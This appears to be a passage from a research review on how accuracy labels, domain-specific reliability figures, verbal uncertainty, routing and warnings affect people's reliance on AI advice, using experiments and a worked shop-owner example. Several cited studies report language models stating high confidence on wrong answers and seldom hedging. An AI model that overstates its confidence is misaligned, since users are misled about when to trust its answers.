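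A further 30 participants faced nine lemons and one good system with full information. They saw a second rating, for the quality of the data behind each system, which let them identify the good system with certainty. Even so, they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to it. Erlei and colleagues put the loss at 147 coins per participant, which at 30 coins per correct answer is about five correct answers out of 30. That implies these participants were right only about half the time on the questions they answered themselves. Overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI could all explain this, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

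The shop owner usually has one assistant, so unless she is willing to change products, an accuracy figure can only help her decide whether to rely on it. In this experiment, accuracy figures for single systems barely changed whether people relied on them. In the lie-detection experiment, where each person had one AI, a low score reduced reliance, but a score in line with expectations had no effect.

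### An average of two different systems

In a third study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 master's students to work out the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. The screen displayed an approximate historical accuracy of 76% for the AI. The students were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, far short of the displayed 76%.

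The 76% accuracy figure shown to students was the average of two models. One had scored 87.9% on a large set of test puzzles, and the other had solved 10 of 16, or 62.5%. Students saw the same figure for both, though they used one model in the first half and the other in the second. The researchers had also favoured hard puzzles. Their appendix covers 206 trials in which the student's first answer differed from the AI's. Judging by its percentages, the AI was right on about 108 of them, or 52%. Students got about 50% of the 206 right, so adopting the AI's answer every time would have gained them only about two percentage points.

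Some of this shortfall would occur even if the stated accuracy were correct, because a person's disagreement with an AI is evidence that the AI may be wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 76% of puzzles with eight options, a student is right on 37%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI would then be right on only about 69% of the puzzles on which they disagree. Its advice can only change the student's answer on those puzzles, so an overall accuracy figure overstates how often the AI is right when its advice matters.

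Every group in the study saw the 76% figure, so the study can't isolate the figure's effect. It does show how an average can mislead about both of its parts. Separate figures for each half of the session would have been more accurate, although the 87.9% came from a general test set and might still have been too high for hard puzzles.

### Telling people where the machine fails

Engineers were studying how to inform people about situation-specific reliability well before chat assistants existed. In 2003, Anthony Masalonis wrote about training operators on how an automated aid's reliability changes with the situation. In 2004, Nasrin Bagheri and Greg Jamieson had people monitor engine readings in a simulated flight task, with help from an automated monitor that was more reliable in some contexts than others. People who knew about this pattern caught more of the monitor's failures and did no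 worse on their other tasks. They could act on the information because they could check the gauges themselves.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports the equivalent experiment for AI advice. It had 225 participants and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, identifying what a satellite image shows, and identifying a bird's species from a photograph. For each task, one group of 25 people worked alone, a second saw the AI's answers, and a third saw those answers plus short notes about the AI's weak spots.

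Each participant judged 30 items. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items. The other ten came from two weak spots of five items each, and the AI was right on two items in one and one item in the other. The notes appeared only on those ten. On a fake-review item, a note might read "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". On an image, it could explain that the AI confuses two particular classes 80% of the time. The researchers took the weak spots from known failures of such models, for example on very short reviews or species that look alike.

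Everyone who saw the AI's answers was also told that it was 90% accurate overall. It was actually right on 73% of the 30 items, because a true 90% rate would have made the session too long. The study therefore compares an overall figure alone with the same figure plus notes, and that figure was too high in both cases.

People with the notes were more accurate than people working alone by about 14 points on reviews and 8 on birds, though the bird result only just reached statistical significance. On satellite images there was no difference. The relevant comparison for labels is with people who saw the AI's answers without notes, and the notes did not significantly raise the overall score above theirs in any of the three tasks. Cabrera and colleagues attribute much of the improvement over working alone to people following the AI more on the unlabelled items.

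The notes clearly beat unlabelled advice on one of the six weak spots, a pair of woodpecker species. People working alone could tell the two birds apart, but people who saw the AI's wrong answers without notes accepted many of them and did worse. The notes brought accuracy back up. Each group had only 25 people and each weak spot only five items, so the study could have missed smaller benefits on the others.

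The notes may also need time to work. On reviews, people with and without notes started at about the same accuracy, but those with notes then improved by about 0.6 points per item, or roughly 18 points over 30 items. A shop owner who sees a label on drug questions twice a year wouldn't get that practice. The notes made no significant difference to how much people reported trusting the AI or how helpful they found it, so attitudes again didn't match behaviour.

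### People must be able to do better once warned

The three tasks differ in what a warned person could do next. The formula for final accuracy used earlier makes this precise. If a label makes someone follow less of the AI's advice on a group of questions, then:

Change in accuracy = fall in share of advice followed × (accuracy of her alternative − AI's accuracy)

A label helps little if it barely changes how often people follow the AI's advice, or if their own accuracy is close to the AI's. On satellite images, people working alone were right about 90% of the time and spotted the AI's mistakes without help, so there was little reliance on wrong advice for the label to prevent. On the woodpeckers, both the change in reliance and the gap in accuracy were large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person is right 80% of the time on these birds, the AI is right 20% of the time, and the label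 reduces the share of advice she follows from 50% to 10%. Her accuracy rises by 0.4 × 60, or 24 points, from 50% to 74%.

People judging reviews alone were right only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Cabrera and colleagues think the notes gave them too little to act on, because knowing that the AI was probably wrong did not tell them whether to override it. That fits what happened, but participants could have made better use of the notes. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who accepted the AI's answer on every unlabelled review and reversed it on every labelled one would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. Participants actually scored below the 73% they would have got by accepting every answer. People may read a low figure as a reason to fall back on their own judgement, even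 when that judgement is poor and they could use the figure better.

Another objection to labels, based on the same arithmetic, is that a developer who knows about a weakness should fix it. Cabrera and colleagues reply that developers can't patch a neural network the way programmers patch ordinary software. Practitioners report that repairing one failure can cause another, and training data for rare cases may be expensive. This reply is weaker for yes/no tasks than for a general assistant, because software could reverse a yes/no answer in the known weak spot but could not do the same to a paragraph about ibuprofen.

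Whether a label helps the shop owner depends on what she does when she doesn't follow the assistant. Suppose the assistant is right on 68% of questions about combining medicines, her own guess would be right 50% of the time, and a label reduces the share of its advice she follows from 80% to 40%. If she falls back on her own guess, her accuracy drops by about 7 points. If her fallback is a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, it rises by about 11 points. A label that shows only "68%" encourages her to guess. Adding the pharmacy's telephone number might help her more than making the percentage more precise.

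### Accuracy on similar cases

The closest comparison of an overall figure with a more specific one comes from *Beyond Predictions*, by Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025). They asked 272 Americans to predict whether a person in census data earned more than $80,000 a year, from details such as age, education and working hours. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned the right answer after each one. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

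To produce a figure for each case, the researchers trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, on the AI's mistakes. A developer could draw domain boundaries the same way. The tree sorted people with similar details into groups, and each label showed the share of a group that the AI had classified correctly, as in "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%". The tree was a modest guide, distinguishing the AI's right answers from its wrong ones 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

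The table gives the scores of all five groups. For the three groups that saw a figure, it also compares their odds of following the AI with the odds for people who saw only its answer. Odds are the share of advice followed divided by the share rejected, so someone who follows 80% of correct advice has odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.32 would raise the share followed to 84%, and multiplying them by 2.23 would raise it to 90%.

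| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| AI's answer | 79.0% | baseline | baseline |
| Answer and overall figure (80%) | 79.6% | × 1.32 | × 1.33 |
| Answer and AI's confidence in it | 82.5% | × 2.06 | × 0.93 |
| Answer, overall figure and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | × 2.23 | × 0.82 |

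The overall figure made people follow the AI more, by almost the same factor whether its advice was right or wrong, so they relied on it more without getting better at judging when to rely on it. Only the increase for right advice was statistically significant, but there were four times as many right answers to measure it on. The case-by-case figures more than doubled the odds of following right advice and did not measurably change the odds of following wrong advice.

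People who saw confidence or the similar-cases figure scored significantly higher than people without AI, but only by about four percentage points, or fewer than two extra correct answers out of 40. The researchers recruited the group without AI in a separate batch, so that comparison wasn't fully randomised. The similar-cases group beat the overall-figure group by only 1.9 points, which is about the size of the uncertainty in the difference between two groups, so chance could easily have produced it.

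The gains were small partly because people were nearly as accurate as the AI, at 78% against 80%, so following more of its advice across the board could hardly help them. The scores above 80% came from combining people's judgment with the AI's.

Behzad and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that the similar-cases figure helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than confidence did. The differences in compliance between the two groups were not statistically significant, and the confidence group had the higher average score.

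### When the figure is high and the answer is wrong

The most useful result for anyone designing a label comes from the eight cases that the AI got wrong. The researchers chose them so that half carried an appropriately low figure and half a misleadingly high one. Where the figure was low, the similar-cases label cut the odds of following the wrong advice to 0.55 times the baseline, and confidence cut them to 0.61 times. Where the figure was high, the label raised the odds to 1.88 times the baseline, and confidence raised them to 2.79 times. These effects roughly cancelled out over the eight errors, so the table shows almost no change for wrong advice.

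A per-domain label will always lead people to follow some wrong answers, even if its figures are perfectly accurate. If the assistant is right on 94% of coding questions, all of its wrong coding answers will carry a 94% label. On this evidence, people would follow those answers more readily than without a label.

How much that matters depends on where the errors fall. In the earlier worked example, the AI gave 60 wrong answers across two domains, 50 of them in the weak one. Accurate domain labels would show a low figure for those 50 and a high figure for the other 10, so only a sixth of the errors would have a misleading label, compared with half in the income experiment. Domain labels should therefore help people reject wrong advice more than the income labels did, provided the gap between the domains is that wide. But as in the worked example, people would also reject more right advice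 in the weak domain.

In everyday use, a high accuracy label might also do less damage for code than for other domains where the AI is strong, because running the code can catch a mistake that the label encouraged the user to accept. A user given tax advice labeled 94% accurate would have no such check.

### Detail without reliability

Showing people more about how the AI reached its answer does not guide them the way per-domain labels do. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable, with advice from an AI that assessed the photographs and the technical specifications separately, then combined the two assessments. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, and others also saw the two separate assessments.

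Showing the separate verdicts raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 63.1%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Adding explanations brought the share to 66.9%. A participant who had accepted the AI's verdict every time would have scored 75%.

Participants treated the separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications as if they were reliability figures. When they could see that the two agreed, they accepted 80.0% of the AI's right verdicts, up from 70.8%, but corrected only 25.0% of its wrong ones, down from 37.5%. Agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen cars on which it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change how much participants relied on the AI. The paper argues that showing such detail will help people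 override the AI only if they are also told what the detail implies about reliability.

A general assistant gives users plenty of similar material, such as sources, reasoning steps and several drafts that agree. Without figures, users have to decide how much weight to give each one. Participants in the car experiment guessed wrong, which increased their reliance.

### Showing people their own accuracy

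To decide when to rely on an AI, people need to know their own accuracy as well as the AI's. The overconfident participants in the lie-detection experiment didn't know their own accuracy, and perhaps neither did the people who declined to use a system they knew to be 90% accurate.

In the 2023 paper *Who Should I Trust: AI or Myself?*, Shuai Ma and colleagues modeled how each participant made decisions to estimate how likely that person was to be right on a given case, based on their expected performance on similar cases. They then either showed this estimate beside the AI's own likelihood of being right or used the comparison, without showing it, to decide how and when to present the AI's advice. In an experiment with 293 people, these methods led to more appropriate trust in the AI than showing its confidence alone.

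The idea fits the formula above because it supplies both of the accuracies in the brackets, but it is hard to apply to the shop owner. To estimate a person's accuracy, the system needs a record of their answers to questions with known solutions, and people mostly ask assistants about things they haven't answered themselves. A developer could perhaps publish a typical figure instead, such as how often adults without medical training answer the same test questions correctly. With invented numbers, the label might read "This assistant: 68%. Most people: 45%. Pharmacists: 96%." That would help her decide what to do more than 68% alone, and it needs no data about her.

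### From subgroups to whole domains

None of these experiments labelled whole domains of a general assistant. Their labels covered short reviews, two kinds of woodpecker, or people with similar census details, all subgroups within one task. Erlei and colleagues used three tasks, but each figure described a system, and participants did not see that a system was better at one task than at another. The three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, described earlier, had real differences in accuracy between tasks but no labels.

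Some features of whole domains should make labels work better. Users know when they have moved from code to medicine, but few would think of a hotel review with four exclamation marks as a separate category. The gap in accuracy between domains could be large, and users would see the same two or three labels many times. At first they also expect nearly the same accuracy everywhere, and the lie-detection experiment suggests that an accuracy figure has the most effect when it is lower than people expect.

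Other features of these studies suggest that labels would help less in practice. Participants chose among a few fixed answers, so they could reject the AI's answer by clicking another. Someone who rejects an assistant's paragraph about drug interactions has no other answer on the screen to choose. In the experiments on reviews, incomes and lies, a typical participant was also not much worse than the AI, or at least believed she wasn't. In medicine and law, the shop owner is often much worse than even a weak assistant, so by the formula, a label that only makes her doubtful would make her decisions worse.

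Cabrera and colleagues advise keeping notes simple and limiting them to weaknesses that are common or have serious consequences, because people stop reading messages that appear all the time. Their notes appeared on a third of the items. A label on every answer, as in the table in the first section, would go against that advice. A developer could show a figure only in domains where it falls well below the overall one, but users would then have to understand that a missing label means the AI performs well there, not that the domain went untested.

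A direct test would use the two-domain design described earlier and show one group no figure, another the overall figure, and a third the figure for each domain. To resemble the shop owner's situation, the experiment would also have to let people spend time asking someone else. The income study comes closest to this design, with an overall figure, a more specific figure and separate counts for right and wrong advice, but it had only one task and participants couldn't ask anyone else.

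## Does expressed uncertainty help people tell strong domains from weak ones?

Unlike a reliability label, expressed uncertainty can change from one answer to the next, so it could warn the shop owner both about medicines in general and about a single doubtful answer. This works only if the model expresses less confidence where it is less accurate, and people rely on its advice less when it expresses less confidence.

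### Calibrated on average, uninformative by domain

Suppose an assistant says it is "80% sure" of every answer. Half of a user's questions are about code, where 95% of its answers are right, and half are about law, where 65% are. Overall, 80% of its answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated by the usual measure, expected calibration error. Researchers calculate this by grouping answers by stated confidence, finding the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging those differences, weighted by group size. Here all the answers fall in one group, with 80% confidence and 80% accuracy, so the error is zero. Calculated separately for each domain, the error is 15 percentage points in both, because the assistant is underconfident on code and overconfident on law.

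The uniform 80% figure also leads the user to treat both domains alike. Suppose she would get 75% of answers right in either domain by looking them up herself. She then follows the assistant everywhere and gets 80% right. If the assistant gave 95% for code and 65% for law, she would look up the law questions and get 85% right overall. A more cautious user, who follows only advice marked above 90%, would look up everything when given the uniform figure and get only 75% right.

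To do more than a domain label, the assistant's confidence would also have to differ between its right and wrong answers about law.

### Does confidence fall where accuracy falls?

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. The last column counts wrong answers for which the model stated a confidence of about 80% or higher.

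| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Confident but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% |
| Mistral (7B) | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% |

Three of the models averaged about 90% confidence although their accuracy differed by up to 8 points, and the least accurate model was the most confident. Only GPT-5's confidence was close to its accuracy. All five models are now out of date.

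The researchers also added notes to the questions, warning that clinical details might be missing. The models' confidence hardly changed, which the researchers count as a failure. But they removed no details, and accuracy hardly changed either, so there was little reason for the models to become less confident.

A harder test replaced the right option with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose it only 19% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. GPT-5 picked a wrong answer in the other cases, although its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%.

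A model's confidence can also seem reliable across a subject as a whole but be misleading in one part of it. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was right every time in most of the test conditions, with average confidence typically between 75% and 85%. In one condition, where signs of Alzheimer's disease competed with signs of depression, the model was right in only four of nine cases, but its average confidence was still 73%. Nine cases are too few for an exact estimate, but a doctor would most need a warning in cases like these.

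*I-CALM* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini had an expected calibration error of about 44 points on law questions and 23 points on mathematics. Most subjects in the test gave similar results, with law and engineering as the main exceptions. The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but if the model was overconfident, as it was on the medical questions, a user who had learned to discount its confidence on mathematics would discount it too little on law.

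Specialised training doesn't guarantee better calibration. On questions about medical images, *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found an average calibration error of 44 points for a model tuned on medical data and 28 points for a general model. The medical model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The two models differ in more than their training data, so the comparison can't show that the tuning caused the worse calibration.

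Developers can train models to give better confidence figures, but the improvement may not carry over to other subjects. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) took models trained on either mathematics or code and tested them on the other. Only one existing training method had matched the paper's own method for calibration on code, and it no longer did after the switch. The paper's method kept its lead in both domains. Developers therefore have to measure both accuracy and calibration in each domain.

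Newer models may be less sensitive to the subject. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models put likelihoods into words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, and the subject hardly affected it. Most models were poorly calibrated, and the subject affected them inconsistently, so users couldn't learn a simple rule such as "trust it less on law". On a second set of tasks, about expressing uncertainty rather than likelihood, no model, including GPT-5.4, scored above 0.40.

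### What "very likely" means

In chat, a user is more likely to see a phrase than a percentage, and phrases are vague even between people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also took it to mean a higher probability when it described a severe condition, such as deafness, than an equally common but milder one, such as insomnia. The shop owner might therefore think "possible kidney damage" is more likely than "possible rounding error".

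The same phrase can also correspond to different probabilities for people and models. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities people attach to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings each. They then fitted a separate set of probabilities to GPT-4o's answers to science questions, choosing those that best predicted which answers were right.

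| Phrase | What people take it to mean | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The values in the right-hand column can't be literal success rates, because then GPT-4o would have been wrong every time it used "likely". The highest and lowest values are exactly 1 and 0, which suggests that the researchers rescaled them to fit that range. The order of the phrases is more informative. People take "very likely" as much stronger than "I think", but in GPT-4o's answers it was the weaker sign of a right answer. The fit used only 300 training questions, so the values for rarer phrases may be unreliable.

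Duan and colleagues also tested how well the ordinary human meanings of GPT-4o's uncertainty phrases predicted whether its answers were correct. On the science questions, these meanings were better predictors than two standard technical measures of uncertainty. On school mathematics problems they scored 0.41, where 0.5 is chance, so the more confident-sounding answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Taking the phrases at face value would therefore have helped a reader judge the science answers but misled them about the mathematics.

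Models also rarely hedge unless a user asks them to. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* that asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses.

### Do people respond to the words?

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, most of them with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When its replies opened with a first-person expression of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seemed to do better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

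*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. People who read the model's normal explanations overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So people can use expressed uncertainty when it is informative, but the model's default wording did not tell them enough.

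People can also like an assistant's wording without learning from it how reliable the advice is. In a 2025 experiment, Zhengtao Xu and colleagues had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with advice from a language model. The model was either more or less accurate, and it expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance. A developer who chose wording by user ratings might therefore use moderate hedging for every subject, like the "80% sure" assistant but with words instead of a number.

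None of these three experiments compared subject areas, but *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) did, using a trivia game. The 50 participants saw a question and the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but never the answer. They could rely on the AI, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or choose to look the answer up later for no points. The table gives the share of replies they relied on in two of the five subject areas.

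| Wording of the reply | College mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 90% | 83% |
| Moderately sure | 59% | 50% |
| Uncertain | 15% | 7% |

Changing the wording from uncertain to certain raised reliance by about 75 points, while changing the subject from law to mathematics raised it by only 7 to 9. The researchers suggest that people still expect computers to be good at calculation. People would therefore trust the same phrase slightly more in mathematics, even if it deserved equal trust in both subjects. The large effect of wording may not carry over to real chats, since participants had no other information to judge by and the points they scored did not affect their pay.

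Small differences in wording also had large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an earlier study of such phrases, found that people relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time. A model that used these two phrases interchangeably would make any difference between its domains harder to detect.

People also judge a phrase against the system's usual tone. In a second experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on moderately sure replies about 5 points less when the AI usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded doubtful. If the shop owner's assistant has sounded certain about code for months, "I think" in an answer about ibuprofen may stand out as a warning, but she may ignore it if the assistant hedges on everything.

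*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) found a similar pattern between languages. The researchers had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted them to include a phrase showing how sure they were. When GPT-4o used a phrase of near-certainty, it was wrong 15% of the time on average, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The two Llama models were wrong 39% and 49% of the time on average when they sounded nearly certain, and they were about as accurate when they sounded doubtful.

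GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases expressed weak certainty. But bilingual people who played a version of the trivia game were more likely to rely on a doubtful reply in Japanese than on its English equivalent. People give each hedge less weight where hedging is normal. Something similar could happen if a model hedged on every medical answer, though Rathi and colleagues did not test that.

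### Uncertainty by word, by step or by answer

A long answer can be sound in one sentence and doubtful in the next, so a single "probably" at the start may not show which parts are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed signals of uncertainty help. They gave 192 Americans with university degrees and no medical job eight hard yes-or-no medical questions each, along with answers GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Half of those answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search Google beside it before deciding.

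Everyone read the same text, but each of the four groups of 48 saw a different display:

- One group saw no uncertainty.
- Another saw a single bar for the whole answer, based on a percentage that the model had given when prompted.
- Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- The last group saw the words shaded in red, with darker shades for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability as it wrote.

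| Uncertainty shown | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Gap (points) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31 | 65.7% |
| Per answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 22 | 61.7% |
| Per reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30 | 64.6% |
| Per word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31 | 64.8% |

Final accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. Marking individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and by almost the same amount for right and wrong answers. The gap in agreement between them stayed at 31 points, so people relied on the AI more without becoming more selective. One possible reason is that a word's probability reflects how predictable the word was, not whether the claim is true. A fluent mistake may therefore have little red marking, and readers may assume the unmarked text is reliable.

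The single bar had the smallest gap, but the difference between groups in how they treated right and wrong answers was not statistically significant. With only eight questions each, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

The step-by-step diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. Participants who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They also felt less sure of their own final answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram made reliability seem clear enough to judge without outside sources.

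Some of the lost checking may have been unnecessary. The diagram group searched the web for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, so they checked the mistakes more often. But if such a diagram beside the ibuprofen answer led the shop owner to skip calling the pharmacist, she would be relying on the model's assessment of its own reasoning instead of an independent check.

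The displays may have failed because people misread them or because the uncertainty estimates carried little information, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers deliberately did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, because they wanted to show what current models produce, and they note that such estimates are often overconfident. All eight questions were also medical, so the experiment can't show whether any display would help people tell medicine from a domain where the AI is stronger. In Behzad and colleagues' income experiment, a confidence figure did make people more likely to follow correct advice.

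Jessica Bo and colleagues have also tested highlighting uncertain parts of an answer, alongside a disclaimer. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *U-Lens* that highlighting is not enough, because users still have to work out what a mark means and what to do about it. In interviews with 12 people, they found that readers who knew little about a topic tended to doubt the whole text, while readers with some knowledge could point to specific conflicts. Their tool ranks the doubtful passages and suggests possible next steps for each. In a test with 18 people, participants checked text more efficiently and found the work less demanding with the tool than with plain confidence marks. Someone who knows nothing about drug interactions would probably benefit most from this help, since she has only a general doubt about the text.

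### Sending uncertain questions to a person

A system could also act on its own uncertainty instead of relying on users to interpret it, by deciding the cases where it is confident and passing the others to a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) compared this kind of routing with disclosure in a fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true.

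The researchers calibrated the model's estimates by sorting its raw scores into 200 groups and replacing each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. They told participants that the estimates were calibrated and showed them the correct answer after each judgement.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw GPT-4o's estimate for every one. When GPT-4o was confident, they would have done better to copy it. When its estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment helped. From these results, the researchers calculated that it was best to let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and otherwise to show people the estimate and let them decide. The researchers then tested five policies on new participants.

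| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the estimate | 74.9% |

Showing people GPT-4o's estimates raised their scores by 3.4 points when they made every decision, but GPT-4o alone would have scored higher, at 73.3%. Routing did better than either, and once it was in place, showing the estimates added only 0.2 points, which could have been chance. Three broad levels worked as well as exact percentages, so a simple display may be enough.

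Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants lost more accuracy through overconfidence in their own information than through neglect of the AI's information. Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting the neglect by only 0.1. Of the statements that participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when its estimate was 100% than when it was 50%, although this did little harm to accuracy.

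The researchers used the same record of human behaviour to predict results for a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which scored 86.4% alone. If people made every decision after seeing its estimates, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, because they would overrule it too often. Routing would reach 86.7%, with people handling 14% of the statements instead of the 45% they would handle with GPT-4o. The prediction assumes that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

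Routing doesn't depend on how users interpret expressed uncertainty, but it still needs confidence that tracks accuracy in each domain. If answers below 75% confidence went to a person, none of the "80% sure" assistant's answers would be sent, and raising the threshold to 85% would send them all. Recalibrating all its answers together would not help, because 80% already matches its average accuracy. The developer would have to recalibrate code and law separately, which would change the 80% to 95% for code and 65% for law. The developer could do this with the same per-domain test results used for a reliability label.

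After that repair, routing would send every legal question to a person, including the 65% that the assistant would have answered correctly. If a lawyer were right on 90% of them, accuracy across code and law would rise from 80% to 92.5%, but somebody would have to pay for the lawyer's time. To send fewer questions, the assistant would need to be more confident in its right legal answers than in its wrong ones.

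A fact-checking website can let software make the final decision, but the shop owner decides for herself which tablets to take. For her, routing would mean that the assistant declines to advise on ibuprofen and refers her to a pharmacist. She could still ignore the referral or ask another assistant that will answer.

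## Do warnings about the limits of competence reduce overreliance?

If an assistant answers the shop owner's ibuprofen question with a warning instead of refusing, she has to decide how much weight to give the warning. Warnings are the easiest form of disclosure to add, because a developer needs neither an accuracy figure nor a model that can express uncertainty, and the main chat products already show a general one. Researchers have tested general disclaimers, warnings about a particular weakness and warnings about a subject, but only some studies measured how much right and wrong advice people then followed.

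### Reminders to check the answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 Americans two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether each person got good or bad advice, so about half of the advice on logic was wrong.

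One group saw GPT-4o's advice unchanged. A second saw it with a reminder at the end to verify the information because the AI might not know the full context. A third saw it with uncertain words marked in red or pink. The fourth saw the reasoning without its conclusion and had to work out the answer themselves.

The table covers only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. For the jar estimates, advice counts as good if it was closer to the truth than the participant's own estimate, and as followed if the participant moved more than halfway towards it.

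| Version of the advice | Logic: good / bad advice followed | Gap (points) | Jars: good / bad advice followed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% / 56% | 10 | 80% / 61% | 19 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% / 44% | 27 | 74% / 53% | 21 |
| Uncertain words marked | 52% / 38% | 14 | 80% / 58% | 22 |
| Conclusion left out | 58% / 37% | 21 | 45% / 45% | 0 |

All three changes made people less likely to follow bad advice on logic. Marking uncertain words and leaving out the conclusion also seemed to make people less likely to follow good advice, though those drops could have been due to chance. The group with the reminder followed good advice slightly more often than the group without it, and was the only group with a significantly better ratio of good to bad advice followed. On the jars, none of the changes improved that ratio, and people who had to work out the number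 themselves followed good and bad advice equally often.

The evidence that the reminder worked on logic is weak. The researchers made twelve comparisons of this ratio, counting the three definitions of "following" for the jars separately. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least one result this strong about 40% of the time. The groups' final accuracy on logic also did not differ reliably.

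*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* bases its remark that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour on this experiment, but the results for the reminder suggest the opposite, if anything. The reminder changed what people did with the logic advice, but they rated its accuracy about the same as the group without a reminder did. Only the coloured marking lowered that rating.

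People saw a reminder to verify, but the researchers had asked them not to consult other sources, so they could only think again. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested similar reminders in a real university course, where students had lecture slides to check against. 199 computer science students in Canada answered a question about how databases lock records, then revised their answers with help from a GPT-4 tutor. For some students, the tutor's replies ended with a request to double-check.

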